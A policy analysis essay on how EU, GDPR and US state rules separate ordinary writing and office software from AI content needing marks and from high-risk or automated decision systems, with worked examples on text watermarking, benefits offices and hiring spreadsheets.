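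The exclusion is partly explained by technology. A text watermark usually works by nudging the model's choice among likely tokens. For example, the software could secretly divide all tokens into two equal groups and draw 70% of its output from the first, compared with about half in ordinary writing. A six-token suggestion would then contain about four tokens from the favoured group. Ordinary text reaches four out of six about a third of the time, so that count can't reliably show that a watermark is present. In the full 340-character text, roughly 57 of 85 tokens would come from the favoured group, even with the typed words diluting the pattern. Ordinary text would reach that count about once in a thousand times.

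In principle, then, marks too faint to detect in one suggestion could become detectable across many. This would be harder with real completions, which are often so predictable that the model has few alternatives to choose from. *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the European Commission's first draft of the code, includes a request for advice on very short texts because marking would reduce their quality. A 200-token limit is a reasonable response if the software writes each text in one piece.

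### What changed between May and July

The Commission consulted on a draft of the guidelines before approving the final text. Both versions define standard editing the same way, including the phrase about not generating new content, but several of the cases around that definition changed.

| Case | May 2026 draft | July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Text and code auto-completion | On neither list of examples | Exempt from the interaction duty |
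| AI agents | Covered if "designed to interact" with people | Covered if "capable of interacting" with people |
| AI-written replies that a person sends | Exempt, with no stated standard of review | Exempt if the person has properly reviewed them |
| AI translation | Needs a mark | Exempt from marking |
| AI summary | Needs a mark | Needs a mark |
| Source code | Exempt, without a definition | Exempt, with a long definition |

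The change for agents matters because a provider controls what it says a product is designed for, while an authority can test what the product is capable of. The change also suits products that gain new tools after release.

The most revealing change is to the treatment of translation, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* lists with summaries as a change of meaning that requires marking. Two months later, translation was exempt under the same definition. The exemption makes sense only if the test for "new content" concerns meaning rather than words, since the software writes every word of a translation. A good translation keeps what the author meant, while summarizing involves choosing what matters and leaving out the rest.

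Whether the output preserves meaning is the better test, but it requires a text to compare the output with. A translation has an original and a grammar correction has an earlier sentence, but a completion has only the half-sentence the writer has typed, so nobody can say whether "arrive on Thursday" preserves the writer's meaning.

The translation exemption also opens a gap. Suppose someone has a chatbot write a long article in English and another tool translate it into German. The English text needs a watermark, but a watermark based on the choice of English tokens will usually not survive translation, and the German text seems to need no mark of its own. Signatories of the code must keep existing marks where they can, but the passage quoted by IPTC (2026), a news industry standards body, is about metadata, which plain text doesn't have.

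Freshfields reports that the first draft of the code required organisations that label deepfakes and published text to classify them as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final version dropped this classification, although its optional icons still separate generated content from modified content. Companies can therefore no longer use the code as an official guide to where assistance ends.

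### Is the test really about deception?

Defenders of the content test can reply that it was never meant to measure autonomy. Article 50 exists to reduce risks such as impersonation, misinformation and fraud. A false news report is just as misleading whether a person accepted it sentence by sentence from autocomplete or an agent posted it on its own. On this view, more autonomous tools don't erode the test, because an agent's article is new text just as a chatbot's is.

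This is a good defence for long texts that software writes in one piece. It also explains exemptions that would look odd in a rule about autonomy. For example, an agent may visit fifty websites by itself without marking anything, because no reader could mistake a web request for human writing.

The defence is weaker for small outputs, because length is a poor guide to whether a text deceives. If software inserts the word "not" into a sentence about whether a product is safe, it reverses the meaning, which goes well beyond standard editing. Yet single words are among the short outputs that need no mark, while a long, accurate summary of a meeting does need one. The exclusion avoids a great deal of pointless marking, but it depends on length, and the Commission doesn't say which rule takes precedence when a tiny output has a large effect.

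A machine-readable mark also does little for someone who doesn't know to look for it. The customer who receives a long AI-written email from the sales manager sees an ordinary email. The rule on visible labels for published text doesn't cover it, because the European Commission doesn't regard professional correspondence as published. To find the watermark, the customer would have to run a detector. IPTC points out that people who check watermarks currently have to try each company's system in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

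This may be acceptable for a delivery date. Managers have long signed letters that somebody else drafted, and the customer mainly needs to know that the company stands behind the promise. It is harder to accept for a letter of condolence or a personal reference, where the reader takes the wording as evidence that the sender thought about it. If the aim were only to prevent deception, these letters would be among the first to need a visible notice, but under the present rules the sender can avoid the notice by reading the letter carefully once.

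The line is also legally uncertain. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026), a digital rights researcher, writes that several key concepts depend on case-by-case assessment, and she expects uncertainty to last until enforcement practice develops. She was writing in June, before the final guidelines, which have since settled how translation and source code are treated. Whether an alteration is substantial still depends on the case.

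### Why code needs no mark

For source code, the content test does not depend on autonomy at all. The Commission defines text as characters that people can read and interpret, which would include code, but expressly excludes it. The exclusion covers anything in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that is meant for a computer to execute. It can also cover comments in ordinary English if they are an integral part of the code.

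The renaming job from earlier therefore needs no mark whether the programmer uses next-edit suggestions, an inline agent or a background agent, because all three produce source code. The code would still need no mark if a company replaced its autocomplete with agents that write entire products.

Only the interaction duty changes as autocomplete becomes agentic. It first applies to the coding agent, unless it is obvious that the agent is an AI. The Commission's example of an obvious case is a coding chatbot available only to professional developers. Cursor and GitHub Copilot would probably not fit that example if students and hobbyists can also sign up. An agent that discusses its pull request with one of the programmer's colleagues may also have to disclose to that colleague that it is an AI.

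It is less clear how the exclusion applies in some cases. The description that an agent writes for a pull request is prose for people to read, so it probably needs a mark if it is long enough, though the comments inside the same pull request probably don't. Web pages are written in HTML, and markup languages are on the excluded list. But visitors read the words between the tags, and it would be absurd to exempt an AI-written article because an agent delivered it as a web page. The rule's purpose suggests that the article should be marked, although the Commission doesn't address the case.

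It justifies the exclusion partly by saying that the marking duty isn't aimed at content that people aren't meant to interpret, verify or act upon. That describes much configuration data, but it doesn't fit code under review well, because a programmer reads that code to verify it. Marking code may also be difficult, since the first draft of the code of practice listed it as an open technical question. A watermark needs several acceptable ways to continue a text, and a programming language often allows only one.

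Still, the exclusion is sensible as a rule about deception. Few people feel deceived when they learn that AI wrote the software they use. A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent wrote a change is usually deciding how closely to check it for security flaws or unrequested edits. Those risks grow as the tool does more by itself, but a duty to mark synthetic content does not address them.

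## When does a tool stop preparing a decision and start shaping it under EU law?

The AI Act's high-risk rules concern decisions about people, so the effect of an output matters more than its wording. Annex III covers only the uses it lists within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For example, the list includes software meant to evaluate whether someone qualifies for a public benefit but, according to the European Commission, not software that only suggests which official should handle the application.

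A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use, unless an exemption applies. The provider has to settle this before the system goes on sale, and adding a human approver doesn't take a system off the list. (A separate route covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and hardly affects office software.)

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system. The Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Article 6(3) filter removes all of these duties. A provider that relies on it only has to document its reasoning and register the system, so it has a strong incentive to argue that its product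 merely prepares decisions.

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on where that line runs. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission had missed a February deadline. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a seller of compliance software, says the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The draft's examples may also change, as the translation example did in the transparency guidelines.

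### Four ways through the filter

A provider can use the filter if its system meets any one of four conditions.

A *narrow procedural task* changes the format, structure or presentation of information without judging it. The European Commission gives the example of a system that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for. Similarly, an immigration office could have software mark exact duplicates and file visa documents under fixed headings that describe what each document is, such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary". Software that scores, ranks or hides documents, or labels them "useful" or "less useful" for the official, is unlikely to qualify, because it judges what the evidence is worth to the decision. This line is fairly clear, but one of the permitted headings is "supporting evidence", and filing a document there requires a judgement about whether it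 supports the application.

The condition on *improving completed human work* requires a finished activity, a result, and software that refines the result without changing the conclusion. Flagging contradictions in a finished report qualifies, but proposing a substantially different solution does not. The refinement also must not change the legal or economic position of the people concerned.

This condition suits a tone checker but fits autocomplete poorly, because autocomplete works while the official is still writing and there is no result yet to improve. Ordinary autocomplete never needs the filter, since it isn't sold for deciding claims. But a benefits agency's case software might complete "We have decided to" with "refuse your application". If the official has already recorded a refusal, the completion only repeats it and might count as procedural. Otherwise, it is hard to see which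 condition the software would meet.

*Detecting decision patterns* lets software do more, provided it acts after the human assessment. An agency could run a system on completed eligibility checks to find those that depart from earlier practice. The system may explain the discrepancy, and an official may change the decision after a proper review. The system may not derive criteria from old decisions and propose a new result.

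A *preparatory task* comes before the assessment and must have very little effect on it. Showing an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines qualifies, because this general information involves no analysis of the applicant's case. A specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not qualify, because the Commission considers it decisive even if the official is free to ignore it.

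The line is strict in practice. Software that flags incomplete forms for the office to return may be exempt, but software that flags claims for a fraud check is high-risk even though an official investigates, because a flagged claimant may face delay or suspension. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the filter "could be narrower than many providers anticipate".

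The draft is also slightly circular. The European Commission says that a system meeting one of the conditions needs no separate risk assessment, but also that providers must read each condition narrowly, in light of the rule that the system should not materially influence the outcome. Under Recital 53, a system meets that rule if it does not affect the substance of the decision. A cautious provider would therefore check both that the system meets a condition and that it does not materially influence the outcome.

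None of the four conditions depends much on autonomy. A system that files thousands of documents unsupervised can be exempt, while one that recommends an outcome to an attentive official cannot. The filter depends on how close the software comes to the substance of a decision. Whatever its maker calls it, a product that grows from completing sentences to recommending outcomes can therefore no longer be exempt.

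### Profiling

The filter never applies to a system in a listed use that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. It must involve a prediction, assessment or judgement, so grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

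This exception can catch systems that would otherwise qualify easily. The European Commission describes a recruitment tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, which could meet the condition on patterns. But the tool also profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics, so it is high-risk, even though the listed use is mainly meant to protect job applicants.

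For document tools, profiling depends largely on whether the software repeats a judgement or makes one. If it copies a doctor's statement that a patient can't stand for long, it has probably not profiled the patient, but it probably has if it concludes from several reports that the patient is unlikely to return to work.

### Splitting one decision into exempt steps

A provider might try to stay within the filter by dividing the work among several modules. Suppose a company sells a benefits office one module that copies income figures from payslips into a table, another that sorts applications into folders marked "above the limit" and "below the limit", and a third that drafts letters for the applicants in each folder. The company could describe these modules as data conversion, categorisation and drafting. Everyone in the "above" folder receives a refusal even though no module recommends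 anything.

Under the draft, the three modules count as one system. If the combined purpose or joint outputs of a split design materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission would assess the design as a whole, and exemptions for individual modules would no longer apply. The same rule covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Such a rule matters more for agents than for other software, because agents divide every task into small steps. An agent working on a benefit claim might search for a file, open it, extract a date, compare it with a deadline and draft a letter. If a regulator assessed each step alone, most would look procedural, and an agent that handled the whole claim could receive more exemptions than a tool that made one recommendation.

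The draft is less clear about agents that choose their own steps. An authority can inspect three modules before anyone uses them, but an agent may put together a different sequence for each instruction. There is then no fixed design to examine, so classification has to rest on the intended purpose. One passage also seems to deny the filter to any system that forms part of an agentic system, even a harmless duplicate detector that an agent calls. The Commission probably doesn't mean this, since elsewhere it requires the linked parts to serve a high-risk purpose. The passage's cross-reference also needs correcting, because it points to a paragraph on an unrelated subject.

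### Can anyone separate the parts of a general assistant?

A procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. This is easy enough to check for a duplicate detector from another supplier, because the office could switch it off and see whether the recommendations change.

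Preparing a decision is much harder to separate from shaping it when the tool is a general assistant, which typically has one chat box. If an official has the assistant list the documents in a file and then asks whether the claimant qualifies, the list is part of the text from which the model produces its answer.

The European Commission's guidelines classify similar uses of AI differently. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt if the handler reviews the information. A tool that supplies general legal provisions can be exempt too. But a chatbot that answers legal questions about that applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. The guidelines treat these as three separate purposes, but an official could prompt one assistant for all three within a minute by asking "How old is she?", "What are the rules on home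 care?" and "Do they cover her?"

The separability test could still work if an authority applied it to the configuration rather than to the model. For example, a provider could sell the office a version with no chat box that only files documents under fixed headings and passes nothing to the tools that recommend outcomes. The filing function would be separable in any ordinary sense, even if the same model made recommendations in another product. With an open chat box, it is hard to see which function the provider would separate.

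The rule on intended purpose makes it even harder for general tools to avoid high-risk classification. The filter depends on which tasks the provider intends, and a tool marketed for almost any use, including high-risk ones, is presumably intended for recommendations as well as indexing. It would therefore be high-risk, since none of the four conditions would exempt it.

The provider can avoid this by consistently excluding the listed uses, but if the benefits office uses the assistant to assess claims anyway, the office can become the provider itself. The original provider would normally have to supply technical documentation, warn of known failures and give access for testing, as the European Union's 2026 amendments specify. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly stated that the system must not become high-risk, so the office would have a provider's duties for software it can't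 inspect.

This arguably goes too far. A council that uses a general assistant only to translate benefit applications would be using a high-risk system, even though the draft guidelines exempt translation. The final guidelines could avoid that result by treating a restricted version of the assistant as a separate system.

### One benefits office and three updates

Suppose an office that decides sickness benefit claims buys an AI assistant to organise its documents. Updates later add functions to the assistant, but an official still signs every decision.

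| What the assistant does | Likely status under the draft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Converts scans to text, files them under fixed headings and marks exact duplicates | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Also summarises the medical reports | Exempt, if the official reviews the relevant information before deciding | The Commission gives nearly this example |
| Also puts the reports that it rates most relevant at the top | High-risk | It ranks the evidence |
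| Also suggests "refuse, no evidence of incapacity after March" | High-risk | It makes a specific recommendation |

The Commission's transparency guidelines require summaries to be marked, yet its draft on high-risk systems treats summarising medical reports as a narrow procedural task. Both positions are defensible because the rules have different aims, but the second is hard to reconcile with the ban on labelling documents "useful". Reducing a 40-page file to one page also involves judging whether each paragraph is useful.

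The European Commission relies on the official to correct for this by reviewing the relevant information in the reports. But the summary is meant to find that information for the official. To save much time, the official has to read only the summary instead of all 40 pages, which lets the software choose the evidence.

A tool can also move from summarising to evaluating without a software update, because the same button could produce either kind of sentence. "The doctor reports back pain since March" repeats what is in the file, while "The reports do not show that the claimant is unable to work" answers the legal question. One sentence of the second kind wouldn't make the product high-risk, because that status depends on a system's intended purpose, not on single outputs. But if the summaries regularly ended that way, the provider would find it difficult to maintain that the product only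 summarises.

The last update is easy to classify because the draft's high-risk examples include a tool that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. If the suggestion draws on the older index and summary functions, they are also part of the high-risk system, even though their code hasn't changed. The provider has to classify the product again before releasing the update. An office that looked only at the original product might not notice that its legal position had changed.

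### Who checks, and from when

A provider can use the filter without prior approval. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must write an assessment that describes the system's intended purpose and explains why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why it doesn't profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The European Commission encourages customers to check the database before they buy.

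The database will be less informative than legislators first planned. The European Union's 2026 amendments kept the registration duty, which the new law calls "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but deleted two items from the entry. One was a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk. The public will therefore be able to see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the system meets it.

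The rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the Official Journal published Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay covers Article 6, including the filter, so no office tool is subject to the high-risk rules yet.

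The Act will apply to systems already on the market at the new start date only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. Later copies of a model get the same treatment if at least one copy was sold in time and the design stays the same.

The timing of an update could therefore determine when the high-risk duties apply. If the benefits assistant starts suggesting outcomes in October 2027, the office might use it until August 2030 without those duties, but if the same update comes in January 2028, they apply immediately. For a private employer's recruitment software, the grace period has no fixed end. Software that changes every few weeks may soon lose it, depending on which changes count as significant, but providers still have a reason to release their most influential features early.

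### When a score is already a decision

The GDPR, by contrast, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, but these exceptions require safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, for example, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

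Scores seemed to fall outside this rule, because a company that calculates a score can say that it decides nothing, and a bank that uses the score can say that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from the agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general explanation. It treated the weighting as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

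The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, which the bank generally couldn't give because it wouldn't know how the score had been calculated.

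Under both the ruling and the filter, the outcome depends on more than who formally decides, and the results for a credit score are similar. Evaluating a person's creditworthiness is a listed use under Annex III and involves profiling, so the filter could not exempt SCHUFA's score from high-risk classification.

But the two laws depend on different facts. The Court considered how much lenders relied on the score in practice, while classification under the AI Act depends on what the provider intended before anyone used the system. Suppose two benefits offices use the same assistant. Officials in one follow 97 of every 100 suggestions, and officials in the other follow 60. The assistant is high-risk under the AI Act in both offices. Under the Court's reasoning, the suggestion might count as the decision in the first office but not in the second. Applying the ruling this way would extend it,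 because the case concerned a score that one company passed to another. The Court also set no percentage.

The GDPR also covers some software that the AI Act leaves out. A fixed formula that automatically refuses every claim above an income limit may not be AI under the Act's definition, but it can still make an automated decision under Article 22. Conversely, a chatbot that gives a case handler a legal opinion on a claim is high-risk under the draft, but stays outside Article 22 if the handler actually weighs the opinion against the file.

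How much staff rely on a tool is a better guide to its effect on people than what it was intended to do, because a tool can become decisive without any change in its design. But reliance is harder to use as a test, because the office can't know how far its staff will rely on a tool until they have worked with it for a while, and by then it has already affected claimants. Even a high rate of agreement with the tool's suggestions is ambiguous, because officials who check the suggestions before following them can produce the same figure as officials who have no time to read the files.

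## How do US state laws separate ordinary software from automated decisions?

Colorado and California both start regulating automated decisions about people on 1 January 2027. Colorado's act covers tools that influence a decision, while California's privacy rules cover only tools that replace the person who would have made it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), writing for an association of privacy professionals in *A view from DC*, calls these "vastly different thresholds".

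Colorado and California both call the regulated category automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and both list ordinary software that doesn't count, including spell-checking and spreadsheets. Colorado exempts most of its listed tools outright, while California exempts its listed tools only if they leave the decision to a person.

### Colorado's exemptions

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) broadly, as technology that processes personal data and produces output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Duties arise only when ADMT materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about work, housing, credit, insurance or health care, and clerical uses don't count. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example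 by ranking or scoring people.

The duties are fairly light. An employer must give notice that it uses such a tool. If it decides against an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the applicant can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the employer 60 days to fix the problem.

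The act excludes fourteen technologies from its definition of ADMT. Ten are security, storage or network tools, such as firewalls and web hosting, which rarely produce a judgement about a person. The other four are calculators, databases, spell-checking and spreadsheets. The exclusion is unconditional for all but spreadsheets, which must require human analysis and must not use machine learning, foundation models or large language models.

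The spreadsheet conditions address products that gain new abilities under an old name. A workbook with a column that sends each row to a language model is no longer an exempt spreadsheet, and an outsider can check for such a column without knowing how the office makes decisions. The act is less clear on whether a spreadsheet "uses" a language model if the program has an AI assistant that nobody has switched on, though presumably it doesn't. Fitting a line through data, which spreadsheets have done for decades, is also a basic method of machine learning, so a workbook with an old regression formula might lose its exemption.

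Spell-checking has no such condition, although language models can do it too. This gap may be smaller than it looks because "spell-checking" describes an activity. Software that rewrites a paragraph is doing something else, even if its maker still sells it as a spell-checker. "Databases" is probably a weaker entry because it describes a type of product. The seller of a database that can run a model on its records and sort people by the result could argue that the whole product is exempt.

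The missing condition could matter in an unusual case. Suppose an employer automatically rejects every applicant whose letter has more than five spelling mistakes. The decision depends entirely on the spell-checker's output, and some people with dyslexia lose their chance at the job. In Colorado, the employer could argue that spell-checking is never ADMT. A good reply is that a separate tool counts the mistakes and rejects applicants, but the act doesn't define where one tool ends and the next begins.

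Another exemption covers a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for "human review of administrative processing". The "of" may be a slip for "or", though the same wording was already in the bill that the Colorado General Assembly first considered. Read literally, the exemption covers only help with reviewing paperwork, but with "or" it would cover a great deal of office work.

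Because of the word "solely", this exemption depends on how someone uses the tool. A recruiter's AI assistant could be exempt when it translates a letter, but not when the recruiter asks it which of two applicants is better. This suits general assistants better than the EU's approach, which depends on the uses the provider intended. But the exemption also requires that an individual use the tool, so it might not cover a background agent that sorts applications overnight on a schedule.

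The last exemption is for systems that chat with consumers to give them information, recommendations or other content. It applies only if nobody advertises, configures or intends the system for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy forbids using its content that way. Any chatbot company could easily add that sentence to its policy. The condition about intention is harder to meet because it applies to any person, including the customer. An employer that sets up a chatbot to interview and score applicants can't rely on the maker's policy. If one recruiter pastes two CVs into a chatbot against company rules, the recruiter's intention alone might end the exemption.

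The duties may still not apply to a tool outside these exemptions, because the act also lists activities that don't count as consequential decisions. These include scheduling, search and telling people about a decision. They also include summarising information for human review, provided the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A recruiter who filters applicants by keyword might therefore call it "search", while the attorney general might call it a classification.

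### What Colorado's 2024 act would have covered

Colorado first passed a broader law, the 2024 Colorado AI Act. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, it was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States and required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care. Legislators replaced its anti-discrimination framework with narrower requirements focused on transparency, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The state never implemented the 2024 version.

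That act also listed spell-checking, calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but no listed tool was exempt if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The employer who rejects people for spelling mistakes would have had a much weaker argument for exemption. In 2026, legislators removed that condition from the list and added a separate one for spreadsheets. The material influence test can't bring the other listed tools back under the law, because it applies only to ADMT, and the 2026 version says they aren't ADMT.

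The required degree of influence changed too. Under the 2024 act, an output could be a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was *capable* of altering the outcome. The new act requires that it *affect* the outcome. Suppose a landlord decides to refuse an application and then sees a low score from a screening tool. The score could have changed the decision in another case, but it didn't change this one. Under the new wording, the landlord can argue that the score had no material influence, which would be hard to disprove.

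The attorney general may address this difficulty with rules that include presumptions, examples and objective indicators. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reported two proposed standards, one for deciding when an output is more than a minimal factor and one for deciding when to presume material influence. With a presumption, the attorney general wouldn't have to prove what the landlord would have done without the score.

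Business groups and consumer groups asked for changes at the time of the public hearing on 26 October 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. The US Chamber of Commerce wants the state to narrow the presumption to the wording of the statute (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It also objects that the state hasn't published an estimate of compliance costs, and that a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind anyone. The Chamber expects the final rules only shortly before the act takes effect, so businesses may have little time to learn how much influence counts as material.

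### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

California's earliest definition of ADMT covered technology that "facilitated" human decisions, according to Syrenis, a seller of privacy software. The formal draft of November 2024 covered technology that executed a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it. Under that draft, a tool substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a key factor, so a manager who relied heavily on a score would have been using ADMT.

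In May 2025, the agency changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace", which it defined as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". The manager's score now falls outside the rules if the manager knows how to interpret it, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The agency's board adopted the text in July 2025.

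The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to concentrate on a "higher-risk use", simplify the rules for businesses and bring them closer to those of other jurisdictions. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. It says it may revisit both definitions.

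The argument about other jurisdictions has since weakened. Colorado's 2026 act covers tools that influence a human decision, and the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores had already brought some such tools under the EU's GDPR. A company that operates in both California and Colorado can't use California's definition to work out its duties in Colorado.

The agency was also under pressure to narrow the rules. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the draft exceeded the agency's authority and interfered with the work of the legislature and governor. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports complaints that the definition could cover nearly all common business software, including spreadsheets and calculators. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged caution.

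The final list of ordinary tools resembles Colorado's, but it covers them only "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". The California Privacy Protection Agency added that businesses can't avoid the rules by configuring a listed tool to make significant decisions without human involvement. The rules would therefore cover an automatic rejection based on spelling mistakes, whatever the employer called the software.

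However, the condition makes the list almost redundant. ADMT is by definition technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a spreadsheet that does neither would be outside the rules even without the list. The list could matter only for a tool that "substantially replaces" a decision-maker without "replacing" one. In its commentary *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations*, the law firm Wyrick Robbins asks what the difference is, since both phrases seem to mean a decision without human involvement. In practice, the list mainly reassures businesses that the rules don't cover their everyday software.

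An earlier draft included examples of when spreadsheet use counts as ADMT, as the National Law Review notes. A business that ran an analysis in a spreadsheet to decide whom to promote was using ADMT, but one that added up scores managers had already given their staff was not. The agency removed the examples as unnecessary, although they explained the distinction more clearly than the final definition does.

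### Objections from both sides

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* responds to comments that interpreted the narrower text in different ways. Some commenters still thought it covered decades-old tools such as hiring platforms and inventory systems. One group of comments argued that a decision based solely on a calculator, "while perhaps not advisable", should be exempt, and asked the agency to add "search term software" to the list so that recruiters could narrow a pool of applicants by keyword. The agency refused both requests because either tool could make a significant decision without human involvement.

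Another commenter worried that the definition would reach "agentic AI systems that automate routine business functions". The agency answered that the rules apply if, and only if, a business uses such a system to make a significant decision about a consumer. This works better than a list of products because it covers an agent that rejects applicants but not one that orders stationery, even if both run on the same software.

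Critics on the other side argued that "replace" was far too narrow. They said a business could avoid the rules if a person had "even glancing involvement" in the decision, which would leave many influential systems without oversight. They cited research showing that people rely too much on automated systems, and said companies had used the same strategy to avoid New York City's law on hiring software. They also complained that companies could in effect certify themselves as exempt.

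The agency replied that its definition is a "clear performance-based standard", and that a business can't certify itself out of the rules if it is using ADMT. That is legally correct, but it only partly answers the complaint, because the business makes the first assessment of its own practices and a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether anyone read the file.

### Three other definitions

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which became law in December 2024, concerns automated decision-making by state agencies. As enacted, it exempts software used mainly for basic computerised processes, such as calculators, spellcheck tools, autocorrect and spreadsheets, provided the software doesn't materially affect anyone's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or welfare. "Autocorrect" is the closest any of these lists comes to autocomplete.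 Because the condition depends on the effect on people, a spreadsheet that cuts off someone's benefits isn't exempt even if an official is involved.

Utah's 2024 AI law defines generative AI partly by its autonomy, as a system trained on data that interacts with people and produces unscripted, human-like output "with limited or no human oversight". If customers ask, businesses must tell them they are dealing with such a system. The same model may no longer count as generative AI if an employee checks every reply before it goes out. The definition clearly covers autonomous agents, but it is less suited to one-tap approvals, because Utah would have to decide whether a tap is more than "limited" oversight.

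California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated-decision systems. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or facilitates a human one, keeping the word "facilitates", which the California Privacy Protection Agency dropped. The rules exempt tools including word processors, spreadsheets and spellchecking, provided they don't make a decision about an employment benefit. The agency cites this list of exemptions as a model for its own condition. A spreadsheet that only facilitates a decision may therefore be exempt when a recruitment platform doing the same thing is not.

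| Law | When a listed tool loses its exemption |
|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (replaced) | It makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Spreadsheets: they use a model or don't require human analysis. Other listed tools: no condition |
| California's privacy rules | It replaces human decision-making |
| California's employment rules | It makes a decision about an employment benefit |
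| New York's LOADinG Act | It materially affects someone's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or welfare |

### One hiring spreadsheet in two states

Suppose a company has 200 applicants for a job and will interview 20. It lists the applicants in a spreadsheet, and a recruiter adds more automation over time. The company is large enough for California's privacy act to apply.

| What happens | Colorado's 2026 act | California's privacy rules |
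|---|---|---|
| The sheet holds test scores, and the recruiter studies them | Exempt | Exempt |
| A formula rejects everyone with less than three years' experience, and nobody checks | Covered | Covered |
| A language-model column summarises each application, and the recruiter reads the files too | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| The column also ranks applicants, and the recruiter reads all 200 files before choosing | Covered if the ranking affects the choice | Exempt |
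| The recruiter opens only the 20 files at the top of the ranking | Covered | Probably covered for the other 180 people |

A tool doesn't need AI to be covered. The formula applies one fixed rule, but the spreadsheet no longer requires human analysis, so it loses Colorado's spreadsheet exemption. Under California's rules, the formula counts as replacing the recruiter.

Once the company adds the summaries, the workbook uses a language model and so loses Colorado's spreadsheet exemption. It can still be exempt under the law's wording on summaries, as long as they contain no inference that materially influences the outcome. "Six years in sales, two as a team leader" meets that condition. "Strong in sales but not ready to lead a team" may not, because it is an evaluation that the recruiter might well act on. Summaries pose much the same difficulty under the European Commission's guidelines on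 high-risk systems.

Changing the column's output from summaries to a ranking may take only a few extra words in its instruction, such as "and rank the applicants from best to worst". In Colorado, that edit could require the company to explain the tool's role to every applicant it rejects, which would mean about 180 letters at the interview stage alone. In California, the edit doesn't change the company's duties as long as the recruiter remains properly involved.

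It is hard to establish whether the ranking affects the outcome. Suppose the recruiter would have picked 15 of the same 20 people without it. The ranking then changed who got the other five interviews. But the company would learn this only if someone repeated the selection without seeing the ranking, and few employers would pay for that. This difficulty is a good reason for Colorado to presume influence when a recruiter uses a ranking to choose candidates.

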